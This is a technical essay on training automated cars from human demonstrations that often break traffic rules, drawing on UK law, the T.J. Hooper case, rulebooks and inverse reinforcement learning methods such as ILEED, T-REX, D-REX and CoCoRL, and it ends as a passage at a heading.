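Habit is also a poor guide to rare harms. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of a crash at a quiet junction is 1 in 10 million for a driver who stops fully and 3 in 10 million for one who rolls through. A driver who rolls through 1,000 such junctions a year would cause one extra crash every 5,000 years, and would reasonably conclude from experience that rolling is safe. A fleet of 50,000 cars doing the same would cause ten extra crashes a year. Experienced drivers could therefore all sincerely believe that rolling is safe and be wrong.

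American courts faced a similar question long before automated cars. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of a radio forecast. The masters of the *Montrose* and *Hooper* missed the forecasts because their personal radios were broken and the tugs' owner had supplied none. Only one line equipped its tugs with receivers, but Judge Learned Hand did not accept common practice as an excuse. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

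The ruling gives less support to written standards than its reputation suggests. Hand found that the industry had no settled custom on receivers, so he did not have to overrule one. He also accepted that the care an industry commonly takes is usually reasonable. The statute on ships' radios required a transmitter for summoning help but did not mention receivers, so the tugs' owner lost without having broken any written rule about them. An engineer can conclude from the case that copying an industry's habits may fall short of reasonable care, and that following its written rules may too.

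### The case for common practice

The Law Commissions concluded that a digital highway code cannot have a precise rule for every situation. People also accept some departures from the rules when given a reason. Of 124 respondents to the consultation, 56% would let an automated car mount the pavement to make way for an emergency vehicle and 52% to avoid a collision, but only 37% to keep traffic moving. In a poll of 2,201 motorists by the RAC, a motoring organisation, 85% accepted going slightly over the speed limit for safety, 75% to avoid braking sharply at the start of a lower limit, and 68% to maintain traffic flow. Neither group represents the public, but support in both was lowest when the reason was traffic flow.

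Strict obedience can also bring a system to a halt. When workers in a dispute "work to rule", they follow every instruction to the letter, and the service slows because it relied on their judgement. Automated cars could have the same effect by accident. *Self-driving cars may need lessons in breaking the law*, by the consultancy Arthur D. Little, estimates that traffic jams could grow by more than 16% while automated cars share roads with people, if the cars fail to edge into gaps. The figure is rough, and squeezing into a gap is often legal, so some of the disruption would come from timidity rather than obedience. Charles Fox, who studies how cars and pedestrians negotiate, told the Law Commissions that a perfectly safe car would make no progress at all, because people would learn that they could always step in front of it. Around 60 of 125 respondents to the Commissions strongly opposed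 letting cars edge through pedestrians, and about 30 argued for it.

Other road users also have expectations about how a car will behave. Canada's transport department told the Law Commissions that differences in speed between vehicles can contribute to crashes, and offered this as an argument for letting automated cars go slightly over the limit in mixed traffic. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recorded evidence that hesitant and unexpected manoeuvres by automated vehicles create risk. But hesitation doesn't necessarily come from obeying the law, and a car can be both lawful and predictable.

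These arguments support particular departures, for reasons that someone can state and check, but they do not justify copying every departure in the data. Even the respondents who favoured some speeding did not want automated cars to go far above the limit on ordinary roads.

### The careful and competent driver

British law takes a third approach and measures automated cars against "careful and competent" drivers. This is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, and the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* extends it to automated vehicles. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously "safely and legally". "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so the test allows for an occasional breach. To judge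 whether a vehicle can travel "safely", the transport secretary must consult a statement of safety principles. The statement must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that they make the roads safer overall.

The Act is stricter once a vehicle is in use. A single traffic infraction gives the transport secretary grounds to vary, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation, so a company can't assume it will escape sanction for breaking a rule that everyone else breaks.

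The UK government's June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*, contains a draft of the principles. It places the standard of a careful and competent driver above that of the average driver, because the average includes skilled people who are not always careful and people who are drunk or distracted. Principle 1 is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code. Under principle 10, any human driving data that a developer uses to judge whether a vehicle is safe should represent drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who "follow traffic rules".

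Principle 10 concerns evidence of safety and does not expressly cover training data. A developer who applied it to training would have to decide whether to filter out whole drivers or individual actions. If each driver at the New Zealand junction stopped at random on 17% of quiet approaches, the rate measured there, only about 3% would stop on two visits in a row, so a filter that kept only consistently law-abiding drivers would keep almost nobody. Filtering individual actions would keep far more data, but a proper stop doesn't show that the driver was obeying the speed limit a minute later.

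Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines that could do better. Others, mostly in industry, objected that nobody had defined a higher standard in a way that a regulator could measure. The chosen standard is also vague, since the replies gave no clear definition of careful and competent driving. The draft also doesn't rank its ten principles, although principle 5, that vehicles should behave predictably, could sometimes conflict with principle 1.

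The scheme is not yet in operation. In June 2026 the official text of the Act still marked the part on authorisation as prospective. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the government intends to put the final statement to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises ministerial correspondence, gives late 2027 as the date for the full framework. Companies were testing cars in London in October 2026 but had not launched passenger services.

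### Sorting the departures

An engineer who has to start training before then can sort the recorded departures into five classes. Each departure is classified together with the kind of situation it occurred in, because rolling through an empty junction with clear sight lines may belong in a different class from the same roll beside a tall hedge.

| Class | Evidence that would place a departure here | What to train toward |
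|---|---|---|
| Conflict between rules | A reconstruction of the scene in which every available action broke some rule | The action that respects the more important rule |
| Justified exception | A compliant action existed but would have done more harm, and independent reviewers who know the facts approve the departure | The departure, under the same conditions only |
| Outdated rule | The hazard behind the rule has gone, or safety held up where an authority relaxed it | The rule, until its owner changes it |
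| Harmful shortcut | More injuries or near misses than compliance in the same situation, or a known way for the departure to cause harm | The written standard |
| Harmless habit | Enough comparable data to rule out a meaningful increase in harm | Either, with the written standard preferable where it costs little |

A useful first question is what else the person could have done. For the railway shunters with the short couplings, the rule conflicted with the job. Copying them would have been deadly, and the remedy was better couplings. Surgeons who skip the critical view of safety because the anatomy is too difficult, and switch to a safer procedure, have made a justified exception. Skipping it in a routine operation is a harmful shortcut. The evidence for the harm is a known mechanism, since the check exists to keep surgeons from confusing the ducts.

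Evidence that a rule is outdated should come from a place where the rule was changed. On the A9 in Scotland, the speed limit for lorries was 40 mph until the authorities raised it to 50, and Zurich Insurance told the Law Commissions that safety then improved. A before-and-after comparison of one road is weak evidence, but it is better than a developer's opinion that a limit is too low.

Telling a harmful shortcut from a harmless habit is the hardest part, because people tend to cut corners when it looks safe. Suppose that in the invented fleet from the first section, with its 23,000 full stops and 77,000 rolls, rolling doubles the crash risk everywhere, from 20 to 40 per million crossings with cross traffic and from 1 to 2 per million at empty junctions. Most of the full stops happened in cross traffic, while most of the rolls happened at empty junctions. The pooled rates would then be about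 13.4 crashes per million for full stops and 4.5 for rolls, so rolling would look three times safer even though it doubles the risk in both situations. The real effect shows up only when stops and rolls are compared within each situation.

A habit that is harmless in an expert's demonstration can also cause harm when a model copies it in another setting. A programmer who leaves a dummy password in a test file endangers nobody, but a model trained on that file may put a password in a program that the public uses.

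If the evidence doesn't show whether a departure from the written standard was a harmful shortcut, it should be treated as one, unless following the standard looks dangerous. Someone other than the development team should review the results, since the team benefits from a smoother ride and a faster launch. The Law Commissions suggested a forum of developers and regulators, like one in Singapore with an independent chair. The reasons for each exception also need a permanent record. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that attaches layers of exceptions to each traffic rule, so that a car can log an illegal manoeuvre as permissible in an emergency.

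### Rulebooks

Conflicts between rules need an order of priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, set out a way of writing one down that they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule is a function r that gives every possible outcome x a score for how badly it breaks the rule, with r(x) = 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities among them. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if every rule that x breaks more badly has a higher-priority rule that x breaks less badly:

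$$r(x) > r(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is a rule } r' \text{ above } r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car on a two-lane road while the oncoming lane is empty. The top rule is to avoid hitting people, and violations are scored by the energy of the impact. The rule below it is to stay on the correct side of the center line, and violations are scored by the number of seconds the car spends across it.

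| Option | Impact energy (kJ) | Seconds across the line |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane, too late to stop | 5 | 0 |
| Cross the line and return at once | 0 | 2 |
| Cross the line and stay out to overtake another car | 0 | 6 |

The top rule eliminates braking in lane. Under the lower rule, about the line, returning at once is the better of the other two options, so the car does that. The lower rule therefore still limits the car's behaviour while the car is breaking it. If the car had been going slowly enough to stop in time, braking would have scored zero on both rules and the car would have stayed in its lane.

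The same choice arises with real cars. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 19 formal driving rules, describes a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane to avoid a fallen scooter rider and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. The Tesla put comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. A model that learned only that drivers sometimes leave their lane would have no basis for treating these cases differently.

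Scoring each rule needs as much care as ordering the rules. Chang and colleagues show that the path ranked best can change depending on whether a car is scored by its single closest pass to another vehicle or by the sum of all its close passes. They found that their rulebooks agreed well with human judgements of driving, which supports the scores but doesn't show whether the humans were right to tolerate a given shortcut. A rule may also have no effect. The 25-rule catalogue in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) includes placeholder rules on turn signals and lane selection that no behaviour can violate.

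Rulebooks offer a way to use both standards. Censi and colleagues propose learning details such as the minimum gap to leave beside an obstacle from local drivers, while the safety rules keep priority. They say this lets a car adapt without ever compromising safety, even if the data are adversarial, but data can still teach a kind of harm that the safety rules omit. Learning the rules themselves from demonstrations is riskier. The system in Deane and Ray's *Symplex* (2025) learned to stay on the road in a traffic simulation, then learned from new expert routes that it could leave the road to avoid a pothole. It finds rules by looking for rewarding actions that the experts never take, so if every expert rolled through stop signs, it would find no rule against doing so.

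Whether the system should make a full stop at a stop sign depends on whether that rule ranks above progress. At an empty junction, rolling through saves a few seconds and serves no higher rule, so a car that ranks the stop above progress will stop. Tesla's rolling-stop function in effect ranked progress above the stop when seven conditions were met. If the driver behind expects a roll and is following too closely, avoiding a collision outranks both, but the car can usually avoid one and still stop by braking earlier and more gently.

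## Inferring what imperfect demonstrators were aiming at

An engineer may want a car to obey the rule to stop at empty junctions, even though 90% of the drivers in the recordings roll through them. Those drivers may have meant to obey the rule and fallen short. If so, a system that inferred their aim could pursue it more reliably than they did. Inverse reinforcement learning is the natural tool for inferring that aim, but it needs a model of how people fall short of their aims, and the recordings alone aren't enough to build one.

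### Noisy rationality

The usual model is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people take better actions more often, but not every time:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

Here Q(s, a) is the value to the person of taking action a in situation s, including its later consequences, and β is how reliably they choose well. They pick at random when β = 0 and almost always take the best action when β is large.

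A driver at an empty junction can stop fully or roll through. Let v be what the driver gains from stopping, such as safety and a clear conscience, and let c be what the stop costs in time. The log-odds of a full stop are then β(v − c). In the invented fleet, drivers stop at 10% of empty junctions, so

$$\beta (v - c) = \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} = -2.20.$$

The recordings determine only this product. If we set c = 1, then β = 2.2 gives v = 0, β = 4.4 gives v = 0.5, and β = 22 gives v = 0.9. So the drivers could be erratic and see no point in stopping, or consistent and think it almost worthwhile. More recordings would make the −2.20 more precise but wouldn't separate β from v. Junctions with cross traffic add a second equation, with log-odds of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, but they also add a second unknown, because stopping is worth more when another car is coming.

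In every solution, v is smaller than c, so a system that maximised the inferred reward would never stop at an empty junction. Behaviour cloning at least reproduces the 10% of full stops, whereas this method treats them as the drivers' mistakes and removes them.

### Indifference or haste

The drivers may instead care about the rule but give in to haste. Suppose haste makes the time cost weigh four times as much at the moment of choosing as it does when the driver thinks about it calmly. Two quite different accounts then fit the recordings equally well:

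| Account | Value of stopping | Cost of stopping | Weight on cost when choosing | β | Log-odds | Full stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers care little | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 4.4 | −2.2 | 10% |
| Drivers care but are hasty | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | −2.2 | 10% |

If the drivers are hasty, a stop is worth twice as much to them as the time it takes, and a car that served their considered aims would always stop. If they care little about stopping, the car would never stop. Recordings from junchions where a stop takes more or less time can't distinguish the two accounts, because the log-odds of stopping are 4.4(0.5 − c) on the indifference account and 1.1(2 − 4c) on the haste account, which are equal for every value c of the time lost.

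Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's aims into actions, biases included. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. The result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

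The simplest explanation isn't necessarily the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. The driver might want nothing and act from fixed habit, or want exactly what they did, including every roll, or want the opposite of everything they did and fail every time. Written as a computer program, each of these explanations is little longer than a description of the behaviour itself. A believable account, which has to specify particular biases and their strengths, is probably longer, although their argument for this is informal. Reversing both the aims and the planner in a believable account also leaves its fit and length almost unchanged, so we can't use simplicity to tell even whether drivers want to avoid crashes.

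The theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how people choose, so it doesn't rule out inference from assumptions. Such inference needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as reasonable that observation can't supply. An engineer could take one from the written standard by assuming that the benefits of a full stop outweigh its drawbacks, and then read the rolling stops as lapses. The preference for stopping would then come from the rule book, and the recordings would add only details such as how to brake. The assumption might also be wrong about the drivers, who may not care about the rule at all. The car should still stop, because the drivers' preferences don't determine which standard it should follow.

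### Learning the bias along with the aim

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), by Owain Evans and colleagues, is an early example of research that tries to infer people's aims and biases together. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, the method looks for specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. It also covers hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward becomes sharply more attractive as it gets close. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but when the thirtieth day arrives, some of them take the $100. A driver who sets out meaning to obey every stop sign but rolls through the first one may have the same bias.

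Inferring a demonstrator's goals by assuming a particular bias works if the engineer has chosen the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who underestimates how long a paper will take, works late into the night and misses the deadline. A system that wrongly attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys working late, and delete the draft so that they could write it again.

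Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They trained a neural network to stand in for the demonstrator, turning a map and a reward into a plan, and then searched for the reward that made the network's plans match the demonstrator's. To get around the impossibility result, they either supplied some tasks in which the reward was known or assumed the demonstrator was close to optimal. They also assumed a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They used simulated demonstrators with built-in biases, such as overconfidence and a tendency to overvalue nearby rewards.

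Learning the planner did better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so poorly that its errors outweighed the gain. The experiments date from 2019, and a better network might reduce those errors, but it would not remove the need for an assumption.

A bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their path doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns more from them. This is hard to apply to the stop sign because nobody has measured the haste.

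### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Other methods avoid modelling psychology and use differences between demonstrators. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced one called ILEED, which needs to know only who gave each demonstration. It treats each person as a mixture of an ideal policy and random choice:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}.$$

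The expertise ρ of person i in situation s runs from 0 (random) to 1 (ideal), and |A| is the number of available actions. ILEED calculates ρ by comparing the skills each situation calls for with the person's skills, and it learns both from the data. Training adjusts the ideal policy and each person's estimated expertise together until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. People whose actions often match the ideal policy get higher expertise estimates and have more influence on the policy.

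ILEED works well when demonstrators' faults are random. In one simulated task, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and nine of the ten demonstrators acted almost entirely at random. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, against 0.18 for behaviour cloning. Beliaev and colleagues also tested it on recordings of six people of varying ability using a robot arm to place a nut on a rod. Averaged over seven mixtures of operators, ILEED scored 66.4 and the best competing imitation method scored 61.6. Across all their experiments, ILEED did best in 21 of 23 settings. It also correctly ranked five groups of chess players by strength without being given their ratings.

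ILEED handles a shared shortcut badly because the shortcut isn't random. If every driver stops at 10% of empty junctions, the equation with two actions becomes 0.1 = ρp + (1 − ρ)/2, where p is how often the ideal driver stops. Solving it gives an ideal driver who stops no more often than the real ones. Full expertise (ρ = 1) gives p = 10%, ρ = 0.9 gives 5.6%, and ρ = 0.8 gives zero. Lower values of ρ would make p negative.

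A law-abiding minority isn't enough for ILEED to find the lawful policy. Suppose a tenth of the drivers always stop, the rest never do, and ILEED estimates expertise at empty junctions separately from expertise elsewhere. The best fit is an ideal driver who never stops. ILEED then rates the nine tenths who never stop as experts and gives the law-abiding tenth an expertise of zero, as if they chose at random whether to stop. It would find the lawful policy only if most of the drivers obeyed the law. Beliaev and colleagues name faults other than random noise as a subject for future work.

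### Learning from rankings

A ranking gives the system information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, start with demonstrations in order from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to give a reward to each moment of a recording, so that the total is higher for the better of any two recordings. If the totals for recordings i and j are R<sub>i</sub> and R<sub>j</sub>, the network's probability that j is better is

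$$P(j \succ i) = \frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}},$$

and training makes the given rankings as probable as possible. A reinforcement-learning program then looks for a policy that earns as much of this reward as it can. The assumption is that whatever separates the bad demonstrations from the mediocre ones also separates the mediocre ones from something better than any of them.

The assumption often holds in video games. Brown and colleagues ranked 12 recordings of half-trained game-playing programs by their true scores, and T-REX then beat the best recording in seven of eight Atari games. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear result.

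A checker can apply the written standard by ranking recordings of the demonstrations. Given two similar approaches to an empty junction, the checker ranks the one where the car stops fully above the one where it rolls through. In a simplified version where the reward depends only on whether the car stopped, the best-fitting reward for a stop is the log-odds that the ranking favours it. If 15% of the pairs were ranked the wrong way round, that reward would be ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, which is still positive. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. With rankings from paid online workers, which were between 63% and 88% accurate, it still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

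If experienced drivers ranked the recordings by what felt normal, they might put rolling stops first, and the reward for stopping would become negative. Ranking by compliance alone would also be a mistake, because a car that stopped and never moved off would rank as high as one that stopped and drove on. The rulebook approach fits well because it ranks recordings first by whether the car stopped, then ranks those that comply by progress and comfort.

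In surgery, the checker's mistakes could spoil many of the pairs. The hypothetical checker has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If an engineer pairs an operation it passed with one it failed, in a hospital where 12% of operations meet the standard, the passed operation is the better one in about 51% of pairs and the worse one in about 1%. In the other 48%, both operations meet the standard or, far more often, neither does. Those pairs can teach the network to reward whatever fooled the checker, though they don't teach it the opposite of the rule. This is another reason to work on the checker's specificity before training.

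T-REX can learn even when every demonstration falls short. If no driver stopped completely but some slowed to 2 mph and others only to 8, ranking the demonstrations by lowest speed would teach the model that slower is better, and the resulting policy might stop completely. T-REX's failures in Hero and Pong are good reasons to test whether it does.

### Ranking by added noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a method that avoids the work of ranking thousands of recordings by hand. D-REX first clones the demonstrator. It then runs the clone repeatedly, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones, and ranks the runs with less noise above those with more. From there it proceeds as T-REX does. D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than chance and that more noise means worse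 behaviour.

D-REX learned from demonstrations by half-trained programs and beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated tasks, including a 418% improvement on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Random actions are a reasonable model of doing worse when a demonstrator is trying to score points and sometimes fumbles.

At a stop sign, the method ranks the drivers' shortcut as the better behaviour. With two actions, random choice produces a full stop half the time, so noise moves the cloned policy towards 50% in every situation:

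| Share of random actions | Full stops, empty junction | Full stops, cross traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 75% |
| 25% | 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 30% | 63% |
| 75% | 40% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

At empty junctions, full stops become more common as noise increases, and D-REX treats whatever is more common in noisy runs as bad behaviour, so it learns to penalise stopping. In the simplified version of the reward, comparing noise-free runs with fully random ones gives a full stop a reward of −2.20, exactly the same as under noisy rationality. A policy trained on this reward never stops at an empty junction and always stops for cross traffic, so it amplifies whichever habit was more common in the demonstrations.

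A real car has continuous controls, and random steering and braking rarely produce a tidy stop, so noise might make full stops rarer and D-REX might reward them. That would be luck, because it would depend on how the engineer represented the controls and not on what the drivers wanted. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects more generally that behaviour in complex tasks may not get steadily worse as noise increases. Its method estimates how expert different demonstrators are, as ILEED does, and avoids D-REX's assumption about noise.

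The remedy is to keep the reward learning but replace the automatic ranking with one based on the written standard. The engineer can still use noise to produce varied runs, as long as the checker ranks them.

### Inferring constraints from what people avoid

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning starts from a goal the engineer knows, such as crossing a city quickly, and infers limits that would explain why the demonstrators didn't pursue it more directly. If drivers never cut across a park, even though doing so would save them two minutes, something probably forbids it. The method alternates between finding the best policy under the currently estimated limits and tightening those limits where the policy does things the demonstrators never did.

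In one common version, the probability of a recording τ is

$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}\,\mathbf{1}[\tau \text{ is allowed}]}{Z},$$

where r(τ) is the known reward, the second factor is 1 if the limits allow the recording and 0 if they don't, and Z adds up the numerator over everything the person could have done. Forbidding something that nobody did makes Z smaller, which makes every recording more probable. Forbidding something that anybody did gives that recording a probability of zero. The invented fleet rolled through empty junctions 72,000 times, so a strict version of the method can't infer a rule against it. Versions that use probabilities instead of yes-or-no limits can tolerate a few violations, but they still depend on violations being rare.

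Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, measured how rare. Simulated agents crossed an open space from corner to corner. The law-abiding ones went around a forbidden area, and the others took what the paper calls the desire line straight across it, much like the walkers in Reason's park. The researchers compared the area their method inferred with the true one, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap:

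| Share of agents ignoring the rule | Match with the true forbidden area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.40 |

Baert and colleagues consider the method robust up to 20%. The exact threshold means little because this was one toy task, but the match fell quickly well before violators became a majority, and at stop signs violators make up 90% of the traffic.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, a method that infers safety limits from drivers' behavior without information about where each driver was going. It represents each driver as a point whose coordinates are averages of driving features, such as speed or time spent off the road. The safe set is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. If each limit caps an average and every driver stays within every limit,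 then any blend of their driving does too. The system can therefore pursue a new goal anywhere inside the shape and is guaranteed to respect the limits, even though nobody wrote them down.

Lindner and colleagues tested this at a simulated four-way junction, with artificial demonstrators that obeyed a shared set of limits. CoCoRL stayed safe throughout and performed well after about 200 demonstrations. With fewer, it sometimes found no usable policy and defaulted to standing still before the junction. It also stayed safe when it learned from left and right turns and then had to go straight. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe following distances, even though every demonstrator had respected them. It treated each limit as a penalty to trade off against progress, and the weights it had learned were wrong for a new task.

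The guarantee holds only if the demonstrations are safe, which Lindner and colleagues name as a main limitation. Suppose one feature is the share of empty junctions a driver rolls through, and it ranges from 80% to 95% across the drivers in the data. The shape then covers only policies in that range, so CoCoRL would exclude always stopping, the only policy that obeys the law. Adding a few drivers who always stop would bring lawful driving inside the shape, but a system told to save time would still roll through 95% of empty junctions.

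*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, which uses a classifier to estimate the probability that a situation resembles one from the demonstrations, instead of inferring the constraints. The system receives the ordinary task reward in familiar situations and a penalty in unfamiliar ones. Training also lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar situations so that it doesn't exceed that of the nearest demonstrated one.

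The researchers recorded 40 demonstrations by people for each of four simulated robot tasks, with no safety violations in any of them. They then compared SafeQIL with a version of the same learning program that ignored safety. "Cost" in the table counts violations:

| Task | Reward, ignoring safety | Cost, ignoring safety | Reward, SafeQIL | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
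| Reach a goal | 27.5 | 49 | 5.3 | 34 | 11.4 |
| Circle within a boundary | 58.8 | 392 | 27.1 | 29 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 | 299 | −3.8 | 70 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 1.5 | 245 | −0.6 | 57 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL cut the cost by between 30% and 92%, but never came close to the demonstrators' cost of zero, and its reward was negative in two tasks. VICRL, an earlier method that infers explicit constraints, reduced the cost to about 5 in the circling task but was no safer than unconstrained training when the task was to reach a goal. So even training on perfect demonstrations leaves a good deal of unsafe behaviour in these tasks.

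With imperfect demonstrations, SafeQIL could penalise a system for obeying the written standard. An ideal classifier compares how often a situation occurs in the demonstrations with how often the system gets into it. Suppose the drivers stop at 10% of empty junctions and the car stops at all of them. The classifier then gives a stationary car at an empty junction a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%, of belonging to the demonstrations. SafeQIL's penalty is the logarithm of that probability, about −2.4, so the car would lose reward for stopping where the drivers usually didn't. Labels can help. *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Prabhakar and Billard, 2021) describes a method that learns from recordings someone has marked as failures, but those marks are again information from outside the behaviour.

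### Evidence that separates aim from habit

Some kinds of evidence could show whether drivers care little or are hasty, because the two accounts make different predictions when either the haste or the reward changes. Using the same invented numbers, suppose some drivers choose in advance whether their car should stop at empty junctions, while others get a bonus for each full stop that is worth as much to them as the time it takes:

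| Situation | Full stops if drivers care little | Full stops if drivers are hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 10% | 10% |
| Choosing the car's behaviour in advance, without haste | 10% | 75% |
| Driving with the bonus, still hasty | 90% | 25% |
| Driving with the bonus, without haste | 90% | 90% |

A driving test resembles the last row. The candidate wants to pass and the marking scheme is public, so the reward is largely known, as in the tasks Shah and colleagues use to learn the planner. A driver who stops at every sign during the test evidently knows the rule and can follow it, so rolling through stop signs later isn't due to lack of skill. But if people are more patient with an examiner beside them, the test doesn't show whether they later roll through signs out of indifference or haste. The assumption that someone plans the same way in both settings is doubtful here. An insurer's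 bonus for stopping during everyday driving would be a better experiment, because the driver would still be in a hurry.

Audited cases are more useful for deciding whether a departure was justified. Surgeons who review a video and know the patient's anatomy can judge whether a colleague skipped the critical view of safety for a good reason. Their verdicts could supply the rankings for T-REX. An audit can also show what people are able to do. The video-review campaign at the Tel Aviv hospital roughly halved the failures, so difficult anatomy can't have caused all of them. But the campaign may have taught surgeons the requirements as well as reminded them to comply, so it doesn't show whether they had lacked knowledge or motivation.

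People can also correct their own behaviour. An engineer could show drivers recordings of their own rolls and ask what they would want a car to do in the same place. The Pennsylvania drivers answered unreliably when asked how often they roll, but this question is about their aim rather than their habit. The answers may still be unreliable, because drivers may say what sounds responsible, and Armstrong and Mindermann point to research in which people's stated values changed with the order of the questions.

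Corrections that take effort are harder to fake. If a supervising driver brakes when the car starts to roll through a stop sign, that is fairly good evidence that they want it to stop. If they do nothing, they may approve of the roll or may not have been paying attention. Settings are easier to interpret because people usually choose them before the drive, but each one should control only one behaviour. With Tesla's "Assertive" mode, someone who wanted quicker lane changes had to accept rolling stops too.

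## Selecting, relabelling and rewriting demonstrations

Behaviour cloning reproduces the mix of actions in the demonstrations. An engineer who wants a car to stop at empty junctions can therefore change that mix without changing the training method. The table lists four ways to do this, from lightest to heaviest intervention.

| Operation | What happens to a clip of a car rolling through | What the engineer needs |
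|---|---|---|
| Filter | It disappears | A checker |
| Reweight | It stays but counts for less | A checker, or a few marked examples of bad driving |
| Replace the action | The situation stays, with braking to a stop as the new right answer | A person or program that knows the right action at each moment |
| Rewrite the example | A new example takes its place | A source of complete, correct examples |

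### Filtering

In the invented fleet, keeping only the clips with full stops leaves 23,000 of the 100,000. A model trained on them has no examples of cars rolling through, so it learns to come to a full stop every time. Every remaining action is one a real driver took in that situation, so the braking still looks human.

Filtering also changes the mix of situations in the training data. Empty junctions made up 80% of the original clips but only 35% of those kept (8,000 of 23,000), because drivers so rarely stop at them. Most of the remaining stops happened in traffic, where drivers wait for another car to pass. A model that can't reliably distinguish empty junctions from busy ones would tend to wait too long at the empty ones. The engineer can restore the 80% share by counting each empty-junction stop 7.5 times, but repeating clips adds no new information.

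Filtering can leave very few examples of rare situations. *Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project, SafeCoder, that searched 145 million code changes for genuine repairs of security flaws and kept 465. It found 71 examples for one common web weakness and only one for another. Filtered data can also still contain bad examples, because the filter keeps any that the checker wrongly passes. To avoid losing data, some engineers keep the bad examples and label them as bad.

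A harder problem is that people who complied may have had a reason that the recording doesn't show. Suppose half of the 8,000 drivers who stopped at "empty" junctions had seen a pedestrian whom the cameras missed. They waited six seconds, and the other half, who were just obeying the sign, waited one. Filtering raises the share of six-second stops in the empty-junction clips from 5% to 50%. A model trained on the filtered clips will wait six seconds at half its stops at deserted junctions, but it would still score 100% on a test that counted full stops.

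The same bias could be more serious in surgery. Surgeons presumably achieve the critical view of safety most often when the anatomy is easy, so keeping only operations that achieve it would leave few examples of inflamed gallbladders, where a system most needs guidance. Engineers can check for this bias if someone recorded the reason for each stop or the severity of each patient's disease. A larger dataset without that information won't help.

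### How Tesla chose its clips

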